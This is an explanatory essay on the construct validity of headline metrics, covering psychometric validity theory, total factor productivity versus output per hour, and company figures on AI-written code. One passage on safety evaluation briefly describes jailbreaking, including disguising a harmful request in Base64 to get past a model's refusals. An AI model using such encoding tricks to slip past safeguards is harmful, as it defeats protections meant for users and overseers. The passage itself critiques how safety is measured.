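# Construct validity of headline metrics for AI capability and safety

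## What construct validity is and how a headline number is made

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, productivity or safety. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for mental tests. It also applies to headline metrics, the single numbers that people report to support a broad claim about a system, team or company. Examples are a language model's benchmark score and the number of lines of code a team merges per engineer.

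Suppose a call centre manager measures productivity by calls per hour. Worker A takes 12 calls an hour and resolves 50% of them, while worker B takes 8 and resolves 90%. B resolves more problems per hour, 7.2 (8 × 0.9) against 6.0 (12 × 0.5), despite taking fewer calls. The call counts are correct, but they are a poor measure of productivity here because they leave out how often each worker solves the problem. The error may grow over time, because A leaves six callers an hour with unsolved problems, and those who ring back add to the count.

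Problems resolved per hour is the better measure, but it also needs justification. Somebody has to decide what counts as "resolved" and who records it, because a worker who records her own results has an incentive to overcount. And if the switchboard sends A the hard calls, part of the gap between 50% and 90% comes from how the calls are assigned.

### From a concept to a score

Productivity in this example is a construct. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl used the word for a postulated attribute of people that testers assume is reflected in test performance. Later writers also apply it to firms and machines. Operationalisation is the step of turning a defined concept into a concrete procedure that yields numbers.

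*Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), a political science paper that draws many of its examples from attempts to measure democracy, distinguishes four levels between an idea and a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to generative AI, with a running example of an attempt to measure how much a language model's output demeans social groups.

| Level | Call centre | Demeaning text, after Wallach and colleagues |
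|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people mean by the word | Being good at the job | Any text that demeans any social group |
| Systematised concept: one explicit definition | Customers' problems solved per hour worked | Particular linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease |
| Indicator or instrument: the scoring procedure | Calls with no repeat call from the same customer within a week, divided by hours on shift | Human annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts |
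| Scores | 6.0 and 7.2 | Number of occurrences in each output |

Adcock and Collier confine measurement validity to the lower three levels. It covers whether the no-repeat-call rule captures solved problems, but not whether a call centre ought to care about solved problems per hour or about how callers feel afterwards. That is a dispute about the concept, which data on repeat calls can't settle. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two questions separate for the further reason that people who could never audit a classifier can still object to a definition. For instance, disabled readers might point out that a list of demeaning patterns omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

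Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the measurement instrument. The widely used stereotyping benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs gave crowdworkers only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide alone whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Similarly, the MATH paper refers to problem-solving abilities and the FrontierMath paper to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research, yet scores on both benchmarks are now cited as evidence of "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues concede that the builders of mathematics benchmarks did some light definitional work, such as choosing whether to score final answers or the steps towards them, but they find no definition explicit enough for anyone to check the instrument against it.

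### Reliability

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. The call centre's phone log is close to perfectly reliable, and that does nothing to make calls per hour a measure of productivity. A simple decomposition helps here:

score = true value + bias + random error

Averaging over *n* independent repetitions shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√*n* but does not change the bias. A benchmark with ten times as many questions of the same kind therefore has a narrower confidence interval but may still measure the wrong quantity.

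Adcock and Collier report two views of how reliability relates to validity. Some methodologists treat validity as only about bias, so a noisy measure can be valid if it is right on average. Others refuse to call a very noisy measure valid, which makes reliability necessary for validity but not sufficient. Adcock and Collier leave the dispute open and focus on bias. For headline metrics, bias is usually the bigger concern because large samples make the noise look small.

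Agreement between judges is also evidence of reliability rather than validity, although evaluators like to offer it as reassurance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers AI agents that deal with simulated customers. A panel of judges may agree perfectly on how well an agent did, but if the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, the judges are agreeing on a distorted result. In partial support, Caban cites an experiment in which an agent's success rate shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

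### Evidence for a reading

Before the 1950s, psychologists typically validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome the test should match. This works when the criterion is what one cares about. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still use a block test that predicts good work. But many traits have no generally accepted criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl addressed that case.

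Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. As a prediction of sweating, the figure needs no interpretation. But if somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other explanations to rule out. X might instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating at failure. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. They called the web of expected relations a nomological network. An interpretation of the score stands as long as the network's predictions come true, and whoever proposes it has to publish enough of the network that others could reject it.

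They also thought that validity comes in degrees and that its degree can sometimes be bounded. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plausibly requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of the variance reflects creativity, which puts the share between 36% and 84%. Few headline AI metrics are reported with even a range this wide.

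Researchers now sort the evidence under a handful of names:

- Content evidence shows that the test's tasks are a fair sample of the domain in the claim. It requires somebody to have defined the domain first.
- Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree.
- Discriminant evidence shows that measures of different constructs agree less. If a reasoning benchmark ranks models just as a trivia quiz does, its ranking is no evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.
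- Predictive evidence shows that the score forecasts an outcome that matters and that nobody used to build the measure.

Psychologists traditionally look for convergent evidence by comparing a new test with one they have already validated, which is hard to do in a young field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the psychologists' multitrait-multimethod test to AI, notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been through such validation, so a comparison may only match one doubtful instrument with another. Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer suggests that this problem can be overcome. The first evidence that a column of mercury tracks heat was that it rose when things felt hot, and touch is a poor criterion. But thermometer readings agreed between observers and fit much more regular laws than sensations did, and eventually people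 could use the thermometer to correct their sense of touch. A benchmark could earn its standing in the same way, but researchers would have to find the laws that its scores fit.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

The psychometrician Messick combined all these kinds of evidence into one judgement about what a score means in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that nobody can validate a test once and for all, because validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, and the same score may support one interpretation but not another. He named two threats to validity.

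Construct underrepresentation, the omission problem, means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, as calls per hour clearly does. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something unrelated to the construct raises or lowers the score. A history exam written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know the history, while a sight-reading test that uses a well-known piece raises the scores of musicians who have practised it. Wallach and colleagues mention that some AI mathematics scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which ought to have no bearing on reasoning.

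Messick expected both threats to be present in every assessment, and he admitted that "irrelevant" is a contentious word. For example, reading skill contaminates a test of historical knowledge, but it is relevant if the score is meant to predict success in a job that involves both reading and history. So the claim a score is meant to support has to be stated before anyone can say which influences on the score are contamination.

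Coaching offers a practical way to check the difference, an idea Cronbach and Meehl took from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test has poor validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If their schoolwork improves too, the test has tracked a real gain.

### The chain from performance to decision

Messick's position leaves an evaluator with many possible kinds of evidence and little guidance on which to collect first. From 1992 onwards, the measurement theorist Michael Kane offered some guidance by treating validation as checking an argument. The evaluator writes down every inference between what the test taker did and what somebody concludes from it, then asks what supports each one. A headline number involves four such inferences.

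1. From the observed performance to a score. The scoring rule has to give credit where it is due.
2. From the score to a wider set of tasks. The tasks in the test have to be numerous enough and typical enough.
3. From performance on the wider set to the construct. Doing well on such tasks has to amount to having the property, or at least be good evidence of it.
4. From the construct to a decision. The property has to be the one on which the decision ought to turn.

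The first steps of this chain hold for calls per hour. The phone log counts A's calls correctly, and A's average this month is a fair guide to next month. The argument fails at the step from calls handled to productivity, because productivity includes solving the problem and the score doesn't depend on that. The information was already missing from the log, which recorded that a call took place but not how it ended, but this matters only when a conclusion depends on it. A manager deciding how many phone lines to rent can still use calls per hour, because that decision doesn't depend on productivity.

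Omissions can also enter at other links. If a call centre samples only weekday mornings, the problem is in the step from the sample to a wider set of tasks, and sampling more mornings will not fix it. Scores on a mathematics benchmark that checks final answers may generalise very well to other problems with final answers but still fail at the step to "reasoning", if reasoning is meant to include producing a sound proof.

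Weaknesses along the chain also compound. Caban illustrates this with invented figures for an agent benchmark. If writing the tasks preserves 70% of the valid signal, simulating users preserves 80% of what remains, and judging preserves 75% of what remains after that, about 42% is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). He presents the product as a heuristic that assumes the losses are independent, and he thinks it is too optimistic when models from one provider do several of these jobs and share their biases. Nobody has good estimates of all three factors for any real benchmark he examined, so the illustration is useful mainly as a warning against checking one link and reporting the result as if it covered the rest.

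### Whether the attribute has to exist

Kane and Messick both treat validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make it a property of the test again. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They complain that validity theory had come to focus on meaning and correlation instead of reference and causes.

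There are good reasons to require that a measured attribute affect the reading, as heat does by making the mercury in a thermometer expand. A tape measure fails this requirement as a vocabulary test because vocabulary has no effect on the reading. One could still assemble respectable convergent evidence for it, because height and vocabulary both grow with age and so correlate across the years of primary school.

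Some constructs do not seem to cause their indicators. Solved problems per hour, for example, summarises solved problems rather than causing them. Wallach and colleagues allow for this when they ask that a definition explain how a concept "either causes or is defined by" what people observe. The causal account arguably suits reasoning ability better than productivity, since one can imagine reasoning ability as something inside a system that produces right answers, while productivity is a ratio that people chose to compute.

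The choice between the accounts matters most for "safety". On the interpretive account, a safety score needs a definition that its users share. Cronbach and Meehl described two psychologists who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so the evidence that persuades one that a test works persuades the other that it does not. A laboratory that defines safety as refusal of harmful requests and a regulator who defines it as few people coming to harm are in the same position. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies of jailbreaking, the practice of prompting a model past its safeguards, equate safety with refusal. They use an example to distinguish a bad definition from bad measurement. If an unsafe response were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus",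 a researcher could detect unsafe responses without a single error and still learn nothing about safety.

Borsboom and colleagues would instead ask whether any single property of the model makes it refuse. There may be no such property. Some attacks disguise a harmful request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. One model may decode the request and decline it, while a weaker model may fail to decode it and reply with something harmless and confused. Both count as having resisted the attack, but for unrelated reasons.

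An evaluator who takes the interpretive view can defend such a score by narrowing the claim to "rarely complies with these requests when people put them in these ways". On the causal account, the narrower claim helps only if it identifies a real cause of the model's behavior. This is hard to establish because so little is known about why models behave as they do, so most evaluators will have to settle for the interpretive standard. It is still worth asking what caused a rise in any safety score, because the cause is sometimes a change in what the model can understand.

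### How the vocabulary reached machine learning

Much of this arrived in machine learning through research on fairness. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the kinds of evidence social scientists use to fairness metrics and, according to Caban, showed that these metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. The same year, Raji and colleagues published a definition of a benchmark that is now often quoted. As reported in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), it says that a benchmark combines one or more datasets with a metric, "conceptualized as representing one or more specific tasks or sets of abilities". Anyone with the dataset and the metric can recompute a score, but it is a further claim that the score represents an ability. Branford and Kraft complain that computer scientists mostly make this claim without a clear definition or evidence,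 and a review of 445 language-model benchmarks largely supports them.

Wallach and colleagues argue that when practitioners validate an instrument by checking it against labelled data, they test only one narrow kind of validity, and that for an abstract concept the labels are themselves somebody's measurements. Cronbach and Meehl made the same point with an imaginary psychiatrist whose ratings of "compulsive rigidity" are the criterion for a test that involves counting dots. The test misses a patient whom the psychiatrist rated as rigid. Asked to explain the rating, the psychiatrist recalls an easy-going man who once leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which suggests that the rating may be wrong rather than the test.

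## Output per worker and total factor productivity

Problems solved per hour was the better measure in the call centre, but the only input it includes is labour. If the manager installs software that drafts answers, each worker may solve more problems an hour, but the company now pays for the software as well as the hours. Economists call output divided by one input single-factor productivity. The input is nearly always labour, measured in hours or workers, as in code merged per engineer. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a weighted combination of all the measured inputs.

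The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes both measures. It calculates labour productivity, its name for output per hour, by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked by everyone in the sector, including the self-employed. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) lists many influences on this ratio, including technology, capital investment, capacity use, managerial skill and workforce effort. Labour productivity can therefore rise without any change in the workers.

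### How economists calculate TFP growth

The standard method comes from Robert Solow's *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Solow started from this equation:

Y = A · F(K, L)

In the production function Y = A · F(K, L), Y is output, K is the services of capital such as buildings, machines and software, and L is labour. F gives the amount that the inputs can produce together, and A, which is total factor productivity (TFP), scales that amount up or down. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, but they can work out how fast it grows.

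For small changes, growth rates add up:

growth of Y = growth of A + α · growth of K + β · growth of L

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises 1% and labour stays the same, and β is the equivalent for labour. Nobody observes these either, so Solow replaced them with shares of income. A firm that takes prices as given will rent capital until the last unit adds just enough output to cover its rental price, r. If output sells at price p, that last unit adds r/p of output. One per cent more capital then raises output by rK/pY per cent, which is the share of the firm's revenue that goes to capital. The same reasoning makes β the share that goes to labour. If doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), the two shares add up to one, and rearranging gives:

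growth of A = growth of Y − α · growth of K − (1 − α) · growth of L

Statisticians can estimate every term on the right-hand side. Solow applied the formula to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour roughly doubled. He attributed about one-eighth of the increase to more capital per hour and seven-eighths to A.

Real data come in years, and the shares drift over time. Statistical offices therefore use the Törnqvist index, which takes changes in natural logarithms (Δ ln) and averages each share over the two years:

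Δ ln A = Δ ln Y − ᾱ · Δ ln K − (1 − ᾱ) · Δ ln L, with ᾱ = ½ (α this year + α last year)

BLS also applies this method within each input, according to its *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). For labor, it groups hours by workers' age, education and sex, and weights each group by its share of the wage bill, so an hour from a highly paid group counts for more. For capital, it combines 90 asset types, weighting each by an estimated rental price.

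The same equation can be turned into an account of output per hour. Write labour input as hours (H) times an index of labour composition (C), which rises when the workforce shifts towards better-paid groups. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives:

Δ ln (Y/H) = Δ ln A + ᾱ · Δ ln (K/H) + (1 − ᾱ) · Δ ln C

Growth in output per hour is thus the sum of TFP growth and the contributions of capital per hour and labour composition. For the US private nonfarm business sector in 2025, BLS estimated these at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points respectively, and total growth at 2.2% (the components do not sum exactly because of rounding). Capital per hour and labour composition together accounted for more than half of the growth.

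### A 30% gain in output per hour

Suppose a company adopts AI tools, and over the next year its output rises 30% with no change in hours. Its capital services, including computing, rise 60%, and capital's share of costs is 0.35. Output per hour has risen 30%. For TFP:

Δ ln A = ln 1.30 − 0.35 · ln 1.60 = 0.262 − 0.165 = 0.098

TFP rose by about 10%, because the company produced 30% more output with about 18% more combined inputs (1.60 to the power 0.35 is 1.18). If capital services had risen by 112% instead of 60%, TFP would not have grown, but output per hour would still have risen by 30%.

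An executive may be right to report that "each hour of work now yields 30% more," but if she says that the company has become 30% more efficient, she leaves out the computing it uses as an input. This is construct underrepresentation, as described in the previous section, and it is easy to miss because 30% is the correct figure for the increase in output per hour.

Growth accounting does not identify causes, so it also does not show that AI caused only 10 of the 30 points. If the company bought the extra computers only because AI had made them worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither the computers nor the extra output, but the formula would still attribute most of the gain to capital.

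### Bought-in AI services

Most companies that use AI pay a provider for access rather than owning the computers it runs on. National accountants class that payment as an intermediate input, something a firm buys from another firm and uses up in production, like electricity or legal advice. The payment's effect on output per worker depends on whether output means gross output, which is roughly everything a firm sells, or value added, which is gross output minus intermediate inputs.

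A hypothetical design agency with ten staff sells $2.0 million of work a year and buys $0.4 million of supplies and services. It then spends a further $0.3 million on AI services and, with the same staff, hours and equipment, sells $2.4 million of work at the old prices.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output per worker | $200,000 | $240,000 | +20% |
| Value added per worker | $160,000 | $170,000 | +6% |

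The formula for TFP based on gross output includes intermediate inputs, weighted by their share of sales. The agency's intermediate inputs rose 75% and averaged just under 25% of its sales, so TFP rose by ln 1.20 − 0.246 · ln 1.75, or about 4.6%. Calculated from value added, TFP rose by the full 6%, because hours and equipment did not change. Both figures describe the same improvement, the first relative to everything the agency sells and the second relative to the smaller amount it produces itself.

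If the agency had bought its own servers at the same yearly cost, they would have counted as capital. Capital costs are not subtracted from value added, so value added per worker would have risen 25%, from $160,000 to $200,000. A firm can therefore substantially change its value added per worker by switching between renting and owning. TFP is less sensitive to the switch because computing counts as an input either way.

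For a whole country, most of this cancels out, since the agency's AI bill is revenue for a provider whose value added also counts. It does not cancel if the provider is abroad. The problem remains within industries, and a joint account by BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, addresses it by combining each industry's output and intermediate inputs with its capital and labour from 1997 to 2024 and deriving TFP from them (BEA, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) outline how the national accounts capture the AI boom, and they regard its macroeconomic effects as only partly understood.

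### The assumptions behind the weights

TFP weights each input by its share of costs. Because these shares come from prices, they have a firmer basis than the weights that the builders of some AI capability indices choose themselves. But cost shares are the right weights only under Solow's assumptions. Firms must take prices as given, minimise costs, produce under constant returns and be able to adjust their inputs freely, so that the price of each input equals the value of what it adds to output.

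Market power violates the first assumption. BLS defines total cost as the value of output less most taxes on production, so it counts everything that does not go to labour or those taxes as a return to capital, including any monopoly profit. If part of that return is monopoly profit, the weight on capital is too high. In the example above, a capital share of 0.30 instead of 0.35 would put TFP growth at 13%, and a share of 0.40 would put it at 8%. This matters now because labour's share of US output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on BLS data. A lower labour share raises the weight on capital, whether the cause is automation or market power.

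Rental prices are also hard to measure because most firms own their capital and pay no rent. BLS has to estimate the rent from the rate of return, depreciation, changes in asset prices and taxes. Depreciation makes a large difference for computing. In a hypothetical case with an 8% return and stable prices, $100 of servers that lose 30% of their value a year cost $38 a year to use, while $100 of buildings that lose 3% cost $11. Weighting the two by purchase price would greatly understate how much capital input a data centre adds.

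The newest official figure may have a similar problem. For the most recent year, BLS has data for only six broad classes of asset instead of 90, so its measure of capital input would not yet reflect a shift within business equipment from longer-lasting machines to servers. If such a shift happened in 2025, BLS has probably understated capital growth and overstated TFP growth, and would correct both when the detailed data arrive.

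### What ends up in the residual

TFP growth is a residual, the part of output growth left over after subtracting the growth in inputs. In an early calculation from 1956, the economist Moses Abramovitz found that US output per head had roughly quadrupled since the 1870s, while combined inputs per head had risen by about 14%. He called the gap "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth.

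BLS is nearly as cautious, describing TFP as the joint effect of technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources "and other factors". TFP also includes errors in the data. If statisticians miss an input, its contribution looks like efficiency. Missing an improvement in quality leads them to understate output and TFP by the same amount.

AI has already made it hard to separate quality from price in software. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), notes that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. Suppose a subscription's price rises 10% and the new features are worth exactly that much. The quality-adjusted price has not changed, and the vendor is producing 10% more software. If statisticians record the whole increase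 as inflation, they will miss the extra output and understate the vendor's TFP. They will also miss the extra input at the firms that subscribe and overstate those firms' TFP.

Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches suspected that better measurement would eliminate most of the residual. In *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967), they found that conventionally measured inputs explained 52% of postwar US output growth. After they corrected for prices, aggregation and how intensively firms used their capital and labour, inputs explained 97%. Edward Denison, another growth accountant, objected that their utilisation adjustment was much too large, and in later work they accepted a sizeable residual. Competent researchers with the same data disagreed about whether TFP had grown much at all, which is a good reason to distrust any small change in it.

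### Idle capacity

Changes in utilisation are still the main problem in interpreting year-to-year changes in TFP. A factory that runs one shift in a slump and two in a boom has the same machines in both, so if statisticians count machines instead of the hours they run, the second shift looks like a gain in efficiency. In the annual figures from FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, TFP rose 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022. Most of that swing is more likely to have come from reopening after the pandemic than from changes in what American firms knew how to do.

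John Fernald, an economist long at the San Francisco Fed, publishes a TFP series adjusted for utilisation. The method, developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball, uses hours per worker as a proxy for effort and machine time, which statisticians can't observe. The proxy works because a firm that suddenly needs more output will lengthen the working week, run its machines for longer and ask its staff to work harder. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2006) estimated that when hours per worker rose 1%, fuller use of inputs added about 1.3% to output in durable-goods manufacturing and about 0.6% outside manufacturing, on top of the effect of the extra hours. Adjusted TFP growth is measured TFP growth minus this utilisation effect.

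The correction for utilisation can be large relative to TFP growth itself. If utilisation added 5% to output in the worked example, because the company had spare capacity when demand picked up, TFP growth would fall from 10% to about 5%. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent US labour productivity growth of roughly 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for utilisation, and that a separate adjustment for hours supports the same conclusion. The argument is plausible but depends on hours per worker being a good proxy for utilisation. The proxy became less reliable if people shortened their working weeks after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to demand.

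### The productivity J-curve

Idle capacity can make TFP look too high in a recovery, and new technology can make it look too low at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains the second effect. Firms that adopt a general purpose technology, one used across the whole economy like electricity or computing, have to retrain people and redesign how they work. This creates intangible capital, which national accountants mostly don't record.

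A hypothetical firm has 100 staff and output of 100. In the first year it takes ten people off customer work to rebuild its processes around AI, and output falls to 90. Hours have not changed, so measured TFP drops 10%, even though the ten people were making something valuable. In the second year they return to customer work, and the new processes lift output to 108. Measured TFP rises 20%, which overstates the gain because some of that output is a return on the new processes, which nobody counted as an asset.

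More generally, measured TFP growth is wrong by roughly the following amount:

error = (income share of intangible capital × growth of its stock) − (output share of intangible investment × growth of that investment)

Early on, the investment grows fast from a small base and the second term dominates, so measured growth is too low. Later, the accumulated stock grows faster than the investment, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, forming a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden capital from how much the stock market valued firms above their measured assets. They estimated that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure when intangibles related to computer hardware and software were included.

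The J-curve argument is serious, but it is also convenient for anyone disappointed by the data. TFP growth would be weak if firms were making large hidden investments in AI, but also if AI were doing very little. Cronbach and Meehl asked that whoever proposes an interpretation give others a way to reject it. The J-curve predicts an upswing but not when it will come, so useful evidence has to come from other sources, such as records of how much staff time firms spend on reorganising. Stock-market valuations are a weaker guide during an AI boom, since they may reflect investors' hopes more than existing processes.

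### What each measure is good for

Output per hour is the right measure for questions about wages and living standards. A country's output per head is its output per hour times the hours worked per head, and over long periods pay can't grow faster than output per hour. This holds whether the extra output came from efficiency or from more machines.

Pay does not track productivity closely over short periods. According to The Tribune, output per hour in US nonfarm business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while real hourly compensation rose 1.0%. Part of the gap arises because BLS deflates pay by consumer prices and output by the prices of what firms produce. But a record low labour share also means that pay has lagged behind output.

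TFP is the measure to use for questions about efficiency, such as whether AI yields more output from the same resources or is mainly a new thing to spend money on. It also matters for living standards, because a country can't keep raising output per hour just by adding machines when each extra machine adds less than the last. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2025) reports an estimate that productivity explains about two-thirds of the differences in income per head between countries, while hours worked and available capital explain the rest.

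### The official figures and what economists make of them

BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest yearly rise in output per hour, for the third quarter of 2026. The 3.6% in November's headlines is that quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Quarterly rates fluctuate and are often revised. In the same release, BLS raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%, according to The Tribune. Total factor productivity comes out only once a year, and the latest figure is a preliminary 0.8% for 2025.

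The table gives average annual growth in the private nonfarm business sector in per cent, from BLS.

| Period | Output per hour | Capital per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Both measures have grown faster since 2019 than in the slow years before, but neither has matched the rates of 2000–07. The pickup is hard to attribute to AI because it started in 2019, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity looks small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, but find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

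The fall in TFP growth from 1.5% to 0.8% has drawn attention because it happened while spending on software was surging. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, compares the slowdown with software investment, which grew 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024 and which BLS treats as a proxy for AI adoption. The contrast is consistent with firms buying more technology without yet getting more from it. But one year of data is weak evidence. BLS's *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised 2024 growth in the slightly wider private business sector from 1.3% to 1.5%, nine months after first publication, and by March 2026 the figure was 1.6%. Revisions of that size could remove a good part of the 0.7-point drop, but not all of it.

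Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but a slow start would not surprise them. How much it adds to annual growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level, which took a long time with earlier technologies. A technology that eventually makes the economy 10% more productive adds about one percentage point a year to growth if adoption takes ten years, but only a third of a point if it takes thirty.

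The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on calls with investors, although a productivity effect isn't clear in aggregate data. Executives have an incentive to sound optimistic about AI, but they may still be right. A firm can accurately report more output per employee even if its spending on computing and AI services absorbs most of the gain.

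The most striking official figure for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) calculates that output per worker there rose 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy. It tentatively suggests that this could be an early sign of gains from AI. But output per worker in the sector had already grown by an average of 7.68% a year since 2010, so only about six percentage points of the rise need a new explanation. The sector also employs only 1.8% of workers, and it includes data centres, where firms have been adding large amounts of capital with few extra staff. Output per worker would rise steeply there even if TFP did not change, as it could in the worked example. The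 joint BEA and BLS account could separate the effect of added capital from TFP growth, but its data stop in 2024, before the jump.

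## Code volume as a measure of what AI adds to software work

Official statistics arrive late, and they mix AI's effect with everything else that changes in a sector. Software companies have a more direct record because they log every code change and its author. Several now publish figures on how much of their code AI writes.

### What the companies count

In *Cloud Next '26* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was more than a quarter in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and 50% by autumn 2025. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports that the 75% refers to code that AI generated and engineers approved, which presumably excludes suggestions that engineers discarded. It is unclear from this description whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes,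 or how it treats a line that AI drafted and an engineer rewrote.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (added to the shared version of its code) as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's executives have publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

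The other figure is that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere the same essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025. Lines per engineer were flat until 2024 and then climbed, so including 2025 would raise the baseline, and 8 times that baseline would be more code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes the baseline to be 2021–2024. He puts the ratio at 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 in the second. He also notes that Anthropic divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored code in the previous twelve months. The result is an average, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

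### A share, a volume and a volume per person

Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% measure AI's share of code authorship. Total merged lines measure volume, and lines per contributor per day measure volume per person. People often quote a share as if it showed how much more a company produces, but a share alone can't show that.

Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a day, all typed by hand. It then adopts AI, which writes 900 of the 1,000 lines while the engineers write 100. AI's share is 90% and output has not changed. If the engineers had instead gone on typing 1,000 lines while AI added 9,000, the share would also be 90%, but output would be ten times as high. In general:

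new volume ÷ old volume = h ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the fraction of the team's code that AI now writes, and h is the number of lines AI does not write now, divided by the total number of lines the team merged before. If s is 0.9, the team merges as many lines as before when h is 0.1, and ten times as many when h is 1.

With Anthropic's figures, s is 0.8 and volume per person is 8 times as high, so h is 1.6. Each contributor would then be merging 60% more code without Claude than they used to merge in total, which is hard to believe of engineers who now write little code by hand. Either Claude's true share is well above 80% (at 95%, h would be 0.4), or much of the remainder was not written by people. The footnote supports the second explanation, at least in part. It says the remainder includes lines by Claude that Anthropic fails to attribute, as well as auto-generated code. Any auto-generated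 code probably counts towards the 8-times figure too.

AI can also write a substantial share of code without adding much to the total volume. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers. The paper estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6%. It appeared in January, so it doesn't cover this year's tools.

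### From keystroke to user

A developer writes lines of code in files and saves related changes together as a commit. She then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review and merge the changes. Eventually somebody packages the project as a release that users can install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code.

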